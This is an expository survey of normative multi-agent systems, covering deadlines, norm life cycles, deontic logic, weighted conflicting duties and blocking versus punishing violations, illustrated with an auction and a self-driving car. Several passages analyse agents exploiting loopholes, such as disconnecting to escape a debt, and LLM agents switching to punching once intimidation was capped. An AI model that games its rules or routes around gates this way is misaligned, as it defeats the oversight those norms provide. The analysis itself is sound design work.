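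- **Achievement:** the agent fulfils the duty at the first moment between s and e when p is true, and violates it at e if there has been no such moment.
- **Maintenance:** the agent violates the duty at the first moment between s and e when p is false, and fulfils it at e if there has been no such moment.

B can fulfil its duty to pay at any time but can violate it only at the deadline. A maintenance duty such as confidentiality can be violated at any time but fulfilled only at the deadline, and prohibitions behave the same way. In the model from *Supporting flexible regulation of crisis management by means of situated artificial institution* (de Brito, Thévin and colleagues, 2016), reaching a norm's aim before its deadline fulfils the norm if it is an obligation and violates it if it is a prohibition.

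García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues observe in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions* that nobody can sanction the violation of an achievement duty, or duty to act, unless it has a deadline. If rule 3 had no date, B could always reply that it would pay tomorrow. B can still break a duty of confidentiality that has no end date, although it could never finish fulfilling it.

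The deadline can also be an event. In an example from Hübner and colleagues, if there is a portal near an agent crossing a grid, the agent must visit it before reaching its destination. An agent that never arrives does not violate this norm. That is harmless for a journey, but if B had to pay "before its next bid", it could keep the money without violating the rule for as long as it stayed out of other auctions.

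When duties begin at different times, each needs its own deadline. In the 2016 crisis model, the mayor's representative has to report before the clock reaches a multiple of 60,000 milliseconds. A representative who takes up the post 59.9 seconds into a minute therefore has a tenth of a second to send the first report. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) uses a safer method, in which the program calculates the deadline when a request arrives and stores it with the request. Checking for lateness then only requires comparing two recorded times.

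### The life cycle of a norm instance

*Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (De Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) adopts a six-part norm format by Panagiotidi and colleagues. Once the activation condition holds, the addressee must keep the maintenance condition true until the deactivation condition holds. An addressee who fails must bring about the repair condition before the timeout.

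| Part | Their example | The auction |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | A driver | The winner |
| Activation | The driver is driving | The auction closes |
| Maintenance | The driver does not cross a red light | Day 3 is not over |
| Deactivation | The driver is no longer driving | The winner has paid 100 |
| Repair | The driver has paid the fine | The winner has paid 110 |
| Timeout | The clock reaches 500 | Day 10 is over |

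The format suits maintenance duties like the driver's. To express an achievement duty, the modeller puts the deadline in the maintenance slot and the required result in the deactivation slot. This reads oddly, since B cannot stop day 3 from ending, but the violation occurs at the right moment.

The monitor creates a separate instance of the norm for each agent and occasion. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) mentions a contract language that can easily express a duty to return a borrowed book but has difficulty with several books and their separate returns. The same problem arises if B wins two auctions at 100 and makes one payment. With a separate instance for each auction, the monitor can record that B has settled one debt and still owes the other.

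Each instance is in one of four states (active, violated, deactivated or failed), and five rules move it between them:

1. If the activation condition holds and the deactivation condition does not, the monitor creates an active instance.
2. An active instance becomes violated when its maintenance condition stops holding.
3. An active instance becomes deactivated when its deactivation condition holds.
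4. A violated instance becomes deactivated when its repair condition holds.
5. A violated instance becomes failed when its timeout condition holds.

If B pays 100 on day 2, its instance goes from active to deactivated. If B pays 110 on day 8, the instance becomes violated at the end of day 3 and deactivated on day 8. If B never pays, the instance becomes violated and then, at the end of day 10, failed. The monitor treats anything it has no record of as false, so a transfer that the bank reports late will look like a default.

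An activation condition that describes an event, such as "the auction closes", is true only when the event happens, so it creates one instance. If the modeller writes "the auction is closed" instead, the condition is still true on day 8, after B has paid 110. B has never paid 100, so the first rule creates a new instance, which is violated immediately because day 3 has passed. B would be in default again straight after making amends.

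Events can also coincide. De Brito, Hübner and Boissier specify that an instance becomes violated if its maintenance condition stops holding just as its deactivation condition starts to hold. This is reasonable if the monitor handles events one at a time. In García-Camino and colleagues' system, however, agents add their events to a shared state for a set period, and then the program applies all its rules together. A monitor that combined the two designs and updated once an hour could process a 23:10 payment together with the midnight deadline, and so treat B as late. It should compare the times of the events, not rely on the order of its updates.

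The state "deactivated" also covers both fulfilment and repair. B's instance ends there whether B pays 100 on time or 110 late, so the final state does not show a violation that a compensation chain would keep on record. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise treats compensation as a separate expectation that leaves the earlier deviation in place. The auction house can keep a record of the violation by logging every change of state with its time, or by replacing "deactivated" with separate states for "fulfilled" and "repaired".

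### Norms that refer to statuses

De Brito, Hübner and Boissier's main contribution is to connect this life cycle with status functions, in a model called Situated Artificial Institutions. In their model, agents, events and states can all have a status. For example, the presence of more than 20 people in a room is a state that may count as a quorum. A norm's conditions refer to these statuses instead of brute facts. The addressee must be an agent status, and the deactivation and repair conditions must be event or state statuses. A program can therefore reject a norm that names "evacuate" as its addressee.

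The other three conditions can combine several statuses and also refer to the normative state itself, so the auction house could require the auctioneer to notify the seller whenever a winner's instance becomes violated.

The worked example is a town in a crisis, such as a flood. Officials sit at interactive tables that detect tagged objects. Whoever checks in at the mayor's table counts as the mayor, and whoever checks in at the fire brigade's table counts as a firefighter. Placing a "launch" object at coordinates (2,2) or sending a certain message counts as evacuating the downtown area. One norm requires the mayor to evacuate secure zones, and the other requires firefighters to evacuate insecure ones.

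| Step | Facts | Statuses | Norm instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The downtown has 200 inhabitants and is in the preventive phase; Bob, Tom, Jim and Ana check in | Bob is the mayor; Tom, Jim and Ana are firefighters; the downtown is secure | Bob's is active |
| 2 | Bob places the launch object | Bob's act is an evacuation | Bob's is deactivated |
| 3 | The downtown has 50 inhabitants and enters the emergency phase | The downtown is insecure | Tom's, Jim's and Ana's are active |
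| 4 | Tom places the launch object; Jim sends the message | Both acts are evacuations | Tom's and Jim's are deactivated; Ana's is active |
| 5 | The downtown returns to the preventive phase | The downtown is secure | Ana's is violated |

Neither norm mentions tables, objects or messages, so the town could switch to a telephone system by rewriting only the constitutive rules.

The last row is missing an entry. At step 5 the downtown is secure again and Bob is still the mayor, so under the activation rule he gets a new duty to evacuate it. The published example lists only his old, deactivated instance. This omission is easy to make because an instance records the agent, the role and the conditions but not when it began, so Bob's old and new duties would look identical. A modeller should give each instance its own number or starting time.

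### One agent's act or everyone's

The deactivation condition also determines who has to act. In the example the condition is an event status, and in the model an event counts only for the agent who produces it. Tom's evacuation therefore doesn't fulfill Ana's duty, and each firefighter has to evacuate the same downtown separately. If the condition were the state "the downtown is evacuated", Tom's act would have fulfilled the duty for all three, because a state counts no matter who brings it about.

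The state version seems better for an evacuation, since three separate orders to clear the same streets are unnecessary. But it counts Ana as having complied, just like Tom, even if she does nothing, and if the residents drive away on their own, all three firefighters have fulfilled their duty. If nobody acts, all three are in breach, including one who had good reason to think that a colleague was dealing with it. The event version is right when each agent's contribution matters, for example if every firefighter has to report her own position. Neither version can express a requirement that at least two of the three act, and de Brito, Hübner and Boissier leave norms for groups to future work.

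Most earlier systems did not give the modeller this choice. Alechina and colleagues found that norms applied to the participants' actions in some architectures and to the state of the organisation in others, and in 2013 they knew of none that supported both.

The auction needs both events and states. Registration should be an event, because each bidder has to register for itself. Payment works better as a state if the seller accepts instalments. If the winner makes two transfers of 50, neither counts as paying 100, and the model cannot combine events in a norm. The state "the winner has paid 100 in total" solves this, as long as the constitutive rule for payment specifies whose money counts.

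### Leaving a role

An instance is also deactivated when the agent loses the status that gave it the duty. If Ana's shift ends at step 4 and she stops counting as a firefighter, she no longer has to evacuate anything. This makes sense for the duties of an office, which pass to the next holder.

The same rule covers a seller who withdraws the item on day 2 and releases B. The auction house can specify that the highest bidder counts as the winner only while the item is on offer. The withdrawal then ends B's status as winner, and with it the duty to pay, so no violation occurs.

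It also gives B a way to avoid paying. In the 2016 model, an agent keeps its status only while it takes part in the system. If the auction worked the same way, B could disconnect on day 2 and owe nothing. Disconnecting on day 4 would also work, because once an instance is violated, the rules treat loss of status like repair. They would deactivate B's instance just as if B had paid the 110. After day 10, the instance would have failed and disconnecting would make no difference.

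An agent that plans ahead could well find this loophole. Hübner and colleagues built an agent that simulates its plans on a copy of the normative system and looks for one that leads to no violation. In their test, the agent's shortest route crossed a restricted traffic zone that closed to agents after step 10. It travelled through the zone until the ban began, then went around the rest. When they changed the ban to apply only at the start, the agent waited six steps and then took the direct route. It complied with the norm both times. But if its plans had included disconnecting from an auction, the same search would have found disconnecting as a way to avoid paying.

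De Brito, Hübner and Boissier acknowledge that duties could instead outlast the role. Whether they should depends on the duty. Another firefighter can take over an evacuation, but nobody takes over B's debt when B leaves. An agent should not control the condition that ends its own duty, so the auction house can make the debt follow from a separate status, "debtor", which begins at closing and ends only when the seller has received payment or releases the debtor.

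This works only if the debtor persists. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, assign obligations to the companies behind the agents, so a debt survives when a company restarts its agent or switches to another model. They also deal with debts that disappear when the parties change their agreement. Suppose a road closure delays a delivery and the companies agree on a new date. The system lists every outstanding obligation, including a payment that is not yet due, and the amendment has to settle what happens to each. On cases designed to test this check, 74% of outcomes were correct with it and 32% without it. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary amendments lose an obligation.

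### Why Ana is in violation

According to de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, Ana violates her duty because she did not evacuate the downtown while it was insecure. Their rules give a different reason. These are the conditions in her instance:

- **Activation:** the downtown is insecure.
- **Maintenance:** the downtown is insecure.
- **Deactivation:** Ana evacuates the downtown.
- **Repair:** none.
- **Timeout:** the downtown is not insecure.

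An active instance becomes violated when its maintenance condition stops holding, so Ana violates the norm because the downtown becomes safe. If it had stayed unsafe for a week, she could have done nothing all week without violating the norm. An agent designed to avoid violations would have a reason to keep the zone dangerous until it had carried out its evacuation.

If the downtown became insecure and then safe again a moment later, Tom, Jim and Ana would all be in violation, even though they had no time to act. Evacuating at the moment it became safe would not help them, because violation takes precedence when evacuation and the return to safety coincide. Since the timeout condition is also true, the next update would move all three instances from violated to failed.

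The original norm has some merit. "Before the danger passes" makes an event the deadline, and a firefighter who ignores people in a flooded street until the water recedes has failed them. But the rules treat her the same as a colleague who had no chance to act.

Law also distinguishes a lapsed condition from a broken duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, states designate organisations called notified bodies. If one no longer meets the requirements, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) points out that no longer meeting the requirements does not violate the earlier obligation.

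A better version of Ana's norm needs a time limit and a way for the duty to end without blame. The language that Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) use in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* has both. An obligation in this language consists of an agent, a maintenance condition, a goal and a deadline. If the agent reaches the goal before the deadline, the obligation is fulfilled, and if the deadline comes first, it is unfulfilled. If the maintenance condition stops holding while the obligation is active, it becomes inactive, which is neither. With a limit of 30 minutes, the firefighters' norm could be:

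```
norm evac: insecure(downtown) & firefighter(A)
 -> obligation(A, insecure(downtown),
               evacuated(A, downtown), '30 minutes').
```

The two versions give different results in most of the cases that matter:

| Case | Original norm | Norm with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana evacuates an insecure downtown after 10 minutes | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The downtown is safe again after one minute, before anyone can act | All three in violation | All three inactive |
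| The downtown is safe again after 20 minutes; Ana has not acted | Violated | Inactive |
| The downtown stays insecure for two hours; Ana does not act | No violation in that time | Unfulfilled after 30 minutes |

*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) similarly uses separate states for expired and violated obligations. Its compliance check fails if an expired obligation appears as violated.

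A modeller who wants to keep the six-part format can get nearly the same result by changing the addressee. The norm is then addressed to "downtown responders", a status that firefighters hold only while the downtown is insecure, and its maintenance condition is "the 30 minutes are not over". When the downtown becomes safe, the firefighters lose this status and their duty ends without a violation. The loss-of-role rule is useful here because firefighters cannot give up the status whenever they like. The timeout should come immediately after the 30 minutes, so that a violation has already become a failure by the time the status lapses.

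Both repairs fail if the downtown switches between the two phases every 20 minutes, because each switch to the emergency phase starts a new 30-minute period and nobody ever has to act. The remedy is to keep counting the downtown as insecure until it has spent, say, an hour in the preventive phase. The 2016 crisis model already has a rule of this type. A zone must have at most 500 inhabitants to start counting as secure, but it stays secure if the number later rises.

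## Conflicting norms, exceptions and uncertain facts

Suppose B wins two auctions at 100 each but has only 150 in its account. It can pay either seller by day 3 but not both, so it will break a rule whatever it does. A monitor can wait and record the violation, but B has to choose before then, and a model meant to guide its choice needs to represent conflicting duties.

### Contradictory obligations

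The simplest conflict is a pair of careless promises. A woman promises one friend that she will meet Jones and another that she will not. With j for "she meets Jones", she has the duties O j and O ¬j. Axiom D of standard deontic logic excludes such a pair and, as with Chisholm's sentences, giving up the axiom still leaves everything obligatory. The derivation shows which principles are responsible:

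1. O j
2. O ¬j
3. O(j ∧ ¬j), because two duties combine into one (aggregation)
4. (j ∧ ¬j) → q is a truth of logic, for any q
5. O q, because whatever follows from a duty is also a duty (inheritance)

Since q can be anything, the two promises about Jones oblige her to burn down the restaurant. Logicians call this deontic explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three families of weaker logics, each blocking one step. Non-aggregative logics reject line 3, and inheritance-free logics reject or restrict the step to line 5. Paraconsistent logics reject line 4, so a contradiction no longer implies everything.

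All three logics reject principles needed to derive duties that are not in conflict. Suppose the woman also ought to visit Tom, and it ought to be that if she visits him, she gives him a letter from Jane. She clearly ought to give him the letter, and this duty has nothing to do with Jones. But deriving it requires combining the two duties and then inferring the duty about the letter from the combination, which none of the three logics allows. Adaptive logics, a more recent remedy, suspend the principles of standard deontic logic only for the duties that actually conflict, so the duty to give Tom the letter can still be derived.

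B's two debts conflict in a different way, because paying both sellers is logically possible but B's account doesn't hold enough money. Standard deontic logic can represent this conflict until the modeller adds the principle that "ought" implies "can". Aggregation then gives B a duty to pay both sellers, and the principle implies that B can, which contradicts the fact that B can't. Since B still owes both sellers, the modeller has to give up either aggregation or the principle.

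Another response is to distinguish provisional duties from final ones. In Plato's dilemma, someone has agreed to meet a friend for lunch but has to rush a choking child to hospital. Meeting the friend is a real duty, but the duty to help the child overrides it. On this view, standard deontic logic describes only the final duties, and something else has to determine which provisional duties prevail.

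### Exceptions and priorities

Defeasible logic does this with rules that other rules can defeat. Its conclusions are provisional, as in an example from Hunter (2018), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*: a struck match lights, but anyone who learns that the match is wet withdraws that conclusion. The version that Governatori and Rotolo use has these parts:

- **Facts**, which are beyond dispute.
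- **Strict rules**, whose conclusions are as certain as their conditions.
- **Defeasible rules**, written with ⇒, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them.
- **Defeaters**, which can block a conclusion but never establish one.
- **A superiority relation**, written with >, which ranks one rule above another.

When facts and strict rules don't settle whether a conclusion q holds, the program accepts q if it passes two tests. At least one rule for q must have all its conditions met. Every rule against q must either have an unmet condition or be weaker than a rule for q whose conditions are all met.

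An auction house could use this for messages sent in error:

- *message*: a message names an amount while the auction is open ⇒ it is a bid
- *error*: the sender reports the message as a mistake before closing ⇒ it is not a bid
- *error* > *message*

B types "1000" instead of "100" and reports the mistake a minute later. Until the report arrives, the condition of *error* is unmet, so the program concludes that the message is a bid. Afterwards both rules apply, and because *error* is stronger, the program concludes that the message is not a bid. If the modeller forgets the last line, the rules block each other and the program reaches neither conclusion. The program would also reach neither conclusion if *error* were written as a defeater. This is a problem if the house must notify senders whose messages are not bids, because that duty applies only when the program concludes that a message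 is not a bid. Without the words "before closing", a winner who regretted the price could claim a typing mistake the next day.

Exceptions to duties have the same form. Suppose some items need an export licence:

- *payment*: an agent is the winner ⇒ it must pay 100 by day 3
- *licence*: an agent is the winner and the licence is pending ⇒ it must not pay yet
- *licence* > *payment*

If the licence is still pending on day 3, B withholds payment and breaks no rule. But rule 4 of the auction demands 110 from "a winner who has not paid by then", so the program would charge B extra even though B followed the rules. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) discuss a similar case, in which a cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. They point out that the exception has to lift the requirement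 that a fence be white as well as the ban on fences. Likewise, rule 4 should apply only to a winner who has *violated* rule 3, not to every winner who has not paid.

Models that rank possible worlds have more trouble with exceptions. Suppose etiquette requires you not to eat with your fingers, unless you are served asparagus, in which case you ought to. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but everybody does in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds therefore contain no asparagus, so you ought not to be served any. By the same reasoning, an item at the auction ought not to need an export licence. Xavier Parent avoids this in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* by adding a second ranking, from normal worlds to exceptional ones. He assesses each duty in the most normal worlds where its condition holds, and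 he does not count a duty as violated where an exception overrides it.

Parent also gives a test for telling exceptions from contrary-to-duty obligations. One duty is an exception to another if the two are incompatible, the first has a more specific condition, and that condition could hold while the agent fulfils the second. A pending licence meets the third requirement, since B could pay while the licence is pending. "If you kill, kill gently" does not meet it, because nobody can kill while fulfilling the duty not to kill.

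The modeller still has to decide which rule is stronger, and the more specific rule does not always win. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the order in which people state norms also matters. If an auction house forbids winners to contact sellers and later requires them to send the seller a delivery address, the duty becomes an exception to the ban. If the ban comes second, it cancels the duty. That result is right if the house meant to repeal the duty, but whoever wrote the ban may have forgotten about addresses. The program should at least report that a new norm has cancelled an old one.

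Sometimes neither rule is stronger, as with B's two debts. If the modeller specifies in a defeasible logic that the two payments exclude each other, each duty blocks the other and the program derives no duty to pay anyone. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) objects to this sceptical approach because it rules out viable obligations too early. The objection is correct in this case, because being unable to pay both sellers does not justify paying neither.

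### A logic for unsure agents

In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) keep conflicting duties in force and have the agent choose the least serious violation. Their logic also covers agents that are unsure of the facts ("doxastic" means "to do with belief").

The designer writes the norms explicitly, as conditional obligations such as O(r | e) and conditional prohibitions such as F(r | c). The logic uses factual detachment, so the program infers O r when e is true. If c is also true, it infers F r as well. This conflict does not cause explosion because O and F apply only to single statements or to other norms, so the formula O(j ∧ ¬j) cannot be written. Engesser and Ciabattoni compare this restriction with the Sanskrit philosophical school of Mīmāṃsā, which took every command to have a single goal. The restriction reduces reasoning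 about duties to ordinary propositional logic and blocks Ross's inference from a duty to post a letter to a duty to post or burn it. However, it also prevents the designer from writing a duty to do one thing or another, such as paying for an item or returning it.

The conditions of norms can refer to beliefs. Bel c means that the agent believes c, and Pos c means that it considers c possible, which is to say that it does not believe ¬c. An agent's beliefs must be consistent, and it must be aware of them, but they can be false.

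Their main example is a self-driving car. Let r be "the car moves right", e "an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind" and c "there is a cyclist on the right". A ban on moving right could take either of these forms:

- F(r | Bel c)
- F(r | Pos c)

A rule can forbid a car to move if it believes a cyclist is present, or forbid it to move unless it believes no cyclist is present. A car that is unsure may move under the first rule but not under the second. The first rule would be dangerous, because a car with a broken camera would never form the belief that triggers it.

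### The car and the cyclist

To make a decision, the program gives each norm a weight and adds up the weights of the norms that each choice would violate. The first version of the example has norms about the road itself:

- O(r | e), with weight 1
- F(r | c), with weight 2

The car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but has no belief either way about a cyclist.

| Choice | Cost with no cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
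|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni judge each choice by the worst case that the agent's beliefs leave open, so the car stays put. This choice is subjectively best, but it may differ from the objectively best one, which someone who could see the whole road would make. If there is a cyclist, that person would also stay put. If the lane is clear, they would move right, and the car is holding up an ambulance needlessly.

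*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) draws the same distinction but compares choices case by case. In one example, taken from John Horty, an agent can bet on a hidden coin. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong bet wins nothing, and not betting wins €10. Not betting is never worse and may be better, so the agent subjectively ought not to bet. This method gives no answer for the car, because moving right is better in one column and staying put is better in the other. The worst-case rule gives one, but only by ignoring the column in which moving right is better.

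Engesser and Ciabattoni then restate the norms in terms of the car's beliefs:

- O(r | Bel e ∧ ¬Pos c), with weight 1
- F(r | Pos c), with weight 1

For the unsure car, moving right now has a cost of 1 and staying put has a cost of 0. These costs are the same whether or not there is a cyclist, because the norms' conditions depend only on what the car believes. An observer who knows all the facts will therefore calculate the same costs as the car. The two norms can never apply together, so neither needs priority over the other.

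The two perspectives provably agree whenever a problem is both *local* and *truthful*. A problem is local if the agent's own beliefs and choices determine which norms exist, when they apply and whether the agent complies. It is truthful if the agent's beliefs about facts outside its control are correct, although the agent can still lack a belief, as the car does.

However, the ambulance is still stuck behind the car. The restatement closes the gap by changing what counts as a violation, so the car may stay put even when the lane is clear. A car whose right-hand camera never worked would always consider a cyclist possible, so it would never have to make way and would never be counted as violating the norm. The designer cannot fix this with a duty to know whether the lane is clear, because the logic cannot require a belief. A duty to check the camera would work, since checking is an action.

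It would also help to keep the original norms in the monitor's log. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding should be excused if they do not know how. An excuse presupposes an unfulfilled duty, so the log can record that the car failed to make way and had an excuse only if it includes the original norms. Under the restated norms alone, it would record no violation, and readers of the log would not see how often ambulances have to wait.

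### Handing the problem to a solver

The restated version has a practical advantage, because a program can translate any local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which efficient solvers exist. Such a problem has hard clauses, which must be true, and soft clauses, which carry weights. The solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all the hard clauses and keep the total weight of the broken soft ones as low as possible. For the car, the translation goes like this:

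1. Make each decision a variable. Here there is only r.
2. Write down when each norm is violated. The car violates the first if Bel e ∧ ¬Pos c ∧ ¬r, and the second if Pos c ∧ r.
3. Replace everything that the car's beliefs settle with "true" or "false". Since Pos c is true, the first condition becomes false and the second becomes r.
4. Introduce a marker for each norm, z₁ and z₂, with hard clauses that make it true exactly when the car violates that norm. So z₁ is false, and z₂ has the same value as r.
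5. Add the soft clauses ¬z₁ and ¬z₂, each with weight 1.

The solver returns "stay put" because setting r to false satisfies every clause, while setting it to true breaks the second soft clause and incurs a penalty of 1.

The translation takes polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of norms, although solving the resulting problem can still be slow. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented it. It also does not cover the first version of the example, where the car would have to compare several possible states of the road.

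### A 10 per cent chance of a cyclist

Engesser and Ciabattoni defend the worst-case rule in a footnote. They argue that assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and that taking an average is unjustified because the possibilities need not be equally likely. This is a fair reply if the agent has no idea how likely each possibility is, but a car may well have estimates it can use to weight the average. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) takes this approach for agents whose actions have uncertain results, and minimises the expected cost of violations.

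If the chance of a cyclist is 10 per cent, moving right has an expected cost of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under the original norms, while staying put has a certain cost of 1. The car therefore moves right under the expected-cost rule but stays put under the worst-case rule.

This counts less against the worst-case rule than it seems to. Under the other rule, with a weight of 2, the car stays only when the chance of a cyclist exceeds 50 per cent. It would therefore swerve into a lane with a 40 per cent chance of hitting someone, which no reasonable driver would do. The fault lies in the weight, which makes endangering a cyclist only twice as bad as delaying an ambulance. With a weight of 100, the car stays whenever the chance is above 1 per cent.

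| Chance of a cyclist | Worst case | Expected cost, weight 2 | Expected cost, weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stay | Move | Move |
| 10% | Stay | Move | Stay |
| 40% | Stay | Move | Stay |
| 60% | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Under the worst-case rule, any weight above 1 leads to the same decision, so a badly chosen weight above 1 does no harm here. The expected-cost rule is better when the weights are right but much worse when they are wrong. However, a car that followed the worst-case rule literally would hardly ever make way, because it can rarely be certain that no cyclist is there. In practice, the designer would have to treat very small probabilities as zero, and would face the same problem in choosing that threshold as in choosing the weight.

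### Where the weights come from

Engesser and Ciabattoni leave the weights to the designer and offer no method for choosing them. They suggest that weights can also handle exceptions, by giving the more specific norm a higher one. The agent then decides correctly, but the model still counts the exception as a violation. If *licence* outweighs *payment*, B correctly withholds its money, yet its total still includes the weight of *payment*, as though it had done something wrong.

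That total would be right in a case of lesser evil. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a norm because its values favour doing so. The norm still prohibits the act. So if B has to choose between two sellers, its record should include the unpaid debt. A designer should write exceptions into the conditions of norms and use weights only for real conflicts.

Ranking duties is less demanding for the designer than assigning them numbers. Hatschka and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for the best consistent set of conclusions. Each duty has a level as well as a weight, and no number of violations on a lower level can outweigh one on a higher level. The designer only has to state which duties outrank which. Duties that outrank no others go on the bottom level, those that outrank only these go on the next, and so on. If several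 lesser duties together should equal a greater one, they all go on the same level with different weights, for example 1 for each of three lesser duties and 3 for the greater one.

They tested this on the video game Pac-man, where the player can get trapped between two ghosts and have to eat one. When they banned eating either ghost, with equal priority, Pac-man ate about 13 blue ghosts and 18 orange ones per 1,000 games. In another version, the ban on blue ghosts had higher priority, and the ban on orange ones lapsed once Pac-man had eaten any ghost. Pac-man then ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones per 1,000 games. The lapse probably accounts for some of the extra orange ghosts, but the drop in blue ones is what the ranking should produce.

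*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks rules for real self-driving cars and measures how badly a car breaks each one. For speeding, the measure can be the time spent above the limit, and for collisions with people, the energy transferred to their bodies. Braking therefore still reduces the violation when a collision is unavoidable. Censi and colleagues would ideally like national regulations to set the priorities after public discussion, with developers settling whatever remains open. That seems right, since other road users, such as cyclists and ambulance crews, did not choose the car's manufacturer.

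When a model adds up the weights of violations, many small ones can outweigh one grave one. Suppose an auctioneer's software gives a weight of 10 to disclosing bidders' bank details and a weight of 1 to each late notice. If a fault forces it to either disclose the details or send eleven notices late, it will disclose the details. For rules of equal rank, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares the largest violation score under each option instead of adding the scores.

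In Engesser and Ciabattoni's system, the result depends on how the designer divides up the norms, because each norm counts at most once per decision. A single norm that all notices must be on time adds 1 to the total penalty however many are late, while eleven separate norms add 11 if all are violated. The designer can protect the bank details by giving the norm that covers them a weight greater than all the lesser norms combined, but has to recheck that weight whenever somebody adds a norm.

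Strict levels remove this problem but create another when the facts are uncertain. If protecting the cyclist is on a higher level than making way, even a one-in-a-million chance that a cyclist is there outweighs the certainty of delaying the ambulance. The car then behaves as it does under the worst-case rule. With weights, the car can accept a very small risk of a grave violation to avoid a certain lesser one, but someone must decide how many delayed ambulances are as bad as one injured cyclist.

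## Blocking violations or punishing them

An agent that weighs its duties may still choose to break one, so an auction house needs a way to deal with winning bidders who would rather not pay. It can design the system so that nonpayment is impossible, which researchers call regimentation. Or it can leave nonpayment possible, detect it and respond, which they call enforcement.

When a norm is regimented, the program tests each action before it takes effect and refuses any that would break the norm. Since no violation occurs, the model needs no violated state, repair or sanction. Enforcing a norm requires a model of the full life cycle of a norm instance. It also requires a source of evidence, a rule that links each violation to a response, and a person or program with the power to carry it out.

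### Gates and fines in one program

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, compare two older systems. ISLANDER, a language for specifying electronic institutions, and AMELI, the platform that runs them, rely entirely on regimentation, so agents can never violate a norm. In S-MOISE+, agents can violate norms, but nothing in the framework responds when they do. Dastani and colleagues propose a programming language that can both block and punish. Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, develop it further and list the two kinds of rule separately. Part of the auction could look like this:

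```
Counts-as rules:
  day_3_over, winner(X), not paid_100(X)  =>  viol_payment(X)
Regimentation rules:
  bid_sent(X), not registered(X)          =>  viol⊥(X)
Sanction rules:
  viol_payment(X)                         =>  fined(X, 60)
```

The symbol viol⊥ marks states that must never occur. When an agent acts, the program computes the state the action would produce. If a regimentation rule applies to that state, the program blocks the action. Otherwise, it uses the counts-as rules to find violations and the sanction rules to impose penalties. In this example, an unregistered agent cannot bid, and a winner who defaults owes a fine of 60 on top of the 110 from rule 4.

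Moving the payment rule to the regimentation list would not make B pay, because blocking actions cannot force B to perform one. The violation is complete only when day 3 ends. If the modeller represents the end of the day as an action by a clock, the program will block that action, and day 3 will last until B pays.

A system can also block an act and punish the attempt. In García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues' *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, every outside agent communicates through a "governor", a program that belongs to the institution. The institution records attempted messages separately from accepted ones. For example, the protocol may let agents leave an auction room at any point, while a norm forbids them to leave before paying. A strict governor never gives an agent that owes money the option to leave. In another version, the agent can try to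 leave, but the attempt fails and costs it 10% of its credit. The second version lets an overseer see which agents tried to leave without paying. However, the fine is proportional to credit, so an agent with a credit of 3,000 loses 300 and one with no credit loses nothing.

The timing of the checks matters too. Aştefănoaei and colleagues define regimentation as the guarantee that a forbidden state never occurs, and enforcement as the guarantee that a sanction eventually follows each violation. They show that a monitor can check after every action and still fail at enforcement. Suppose a driver runs a red light and the automatic fine takes his account below the bank's limit. That is a new violation, but the monitor has already finished checking and never punishes it. Applying the rules repeatedly until nothing changes fixes this, although the process may never end. Enforcement is also a weak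 guarantee, since a fine that arrives after B has emptied its account still satisfies the definition.

### What a gate needs

A gate can be very reliable within its own rules. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated settlement with a ledger that checks every attempted act against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. When a trusted source gave the inhabitants false information, they tried to act on it 5,455 times, about 900 in each run, and the ledger refused every attempt. This protected the record but did not keep the agents from wasting their time. None of the agents was looking for a way around the ledger.

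*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested gates on agents with worse intentions. It simulated a town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model, that could punch, intimidate and rob one another and set fire to buildings. When the gate refused every criminal action, no crimes occurred in any run. Crimes were easy to block because each one used one of four named tools. Another condition allowed a limited number of crimes of each type, and in one run the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A gate that blocked only intimidation would presumably have led to the same switch.

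Some norms concern a state of the world that no single action controls. Ghoroghi points out that a building's software can block a command that would break such a norm but cannot rule out a violation. For instance, it can block a command to turn up the heating in a room that is already too warm, but the sun may still overheat the room.

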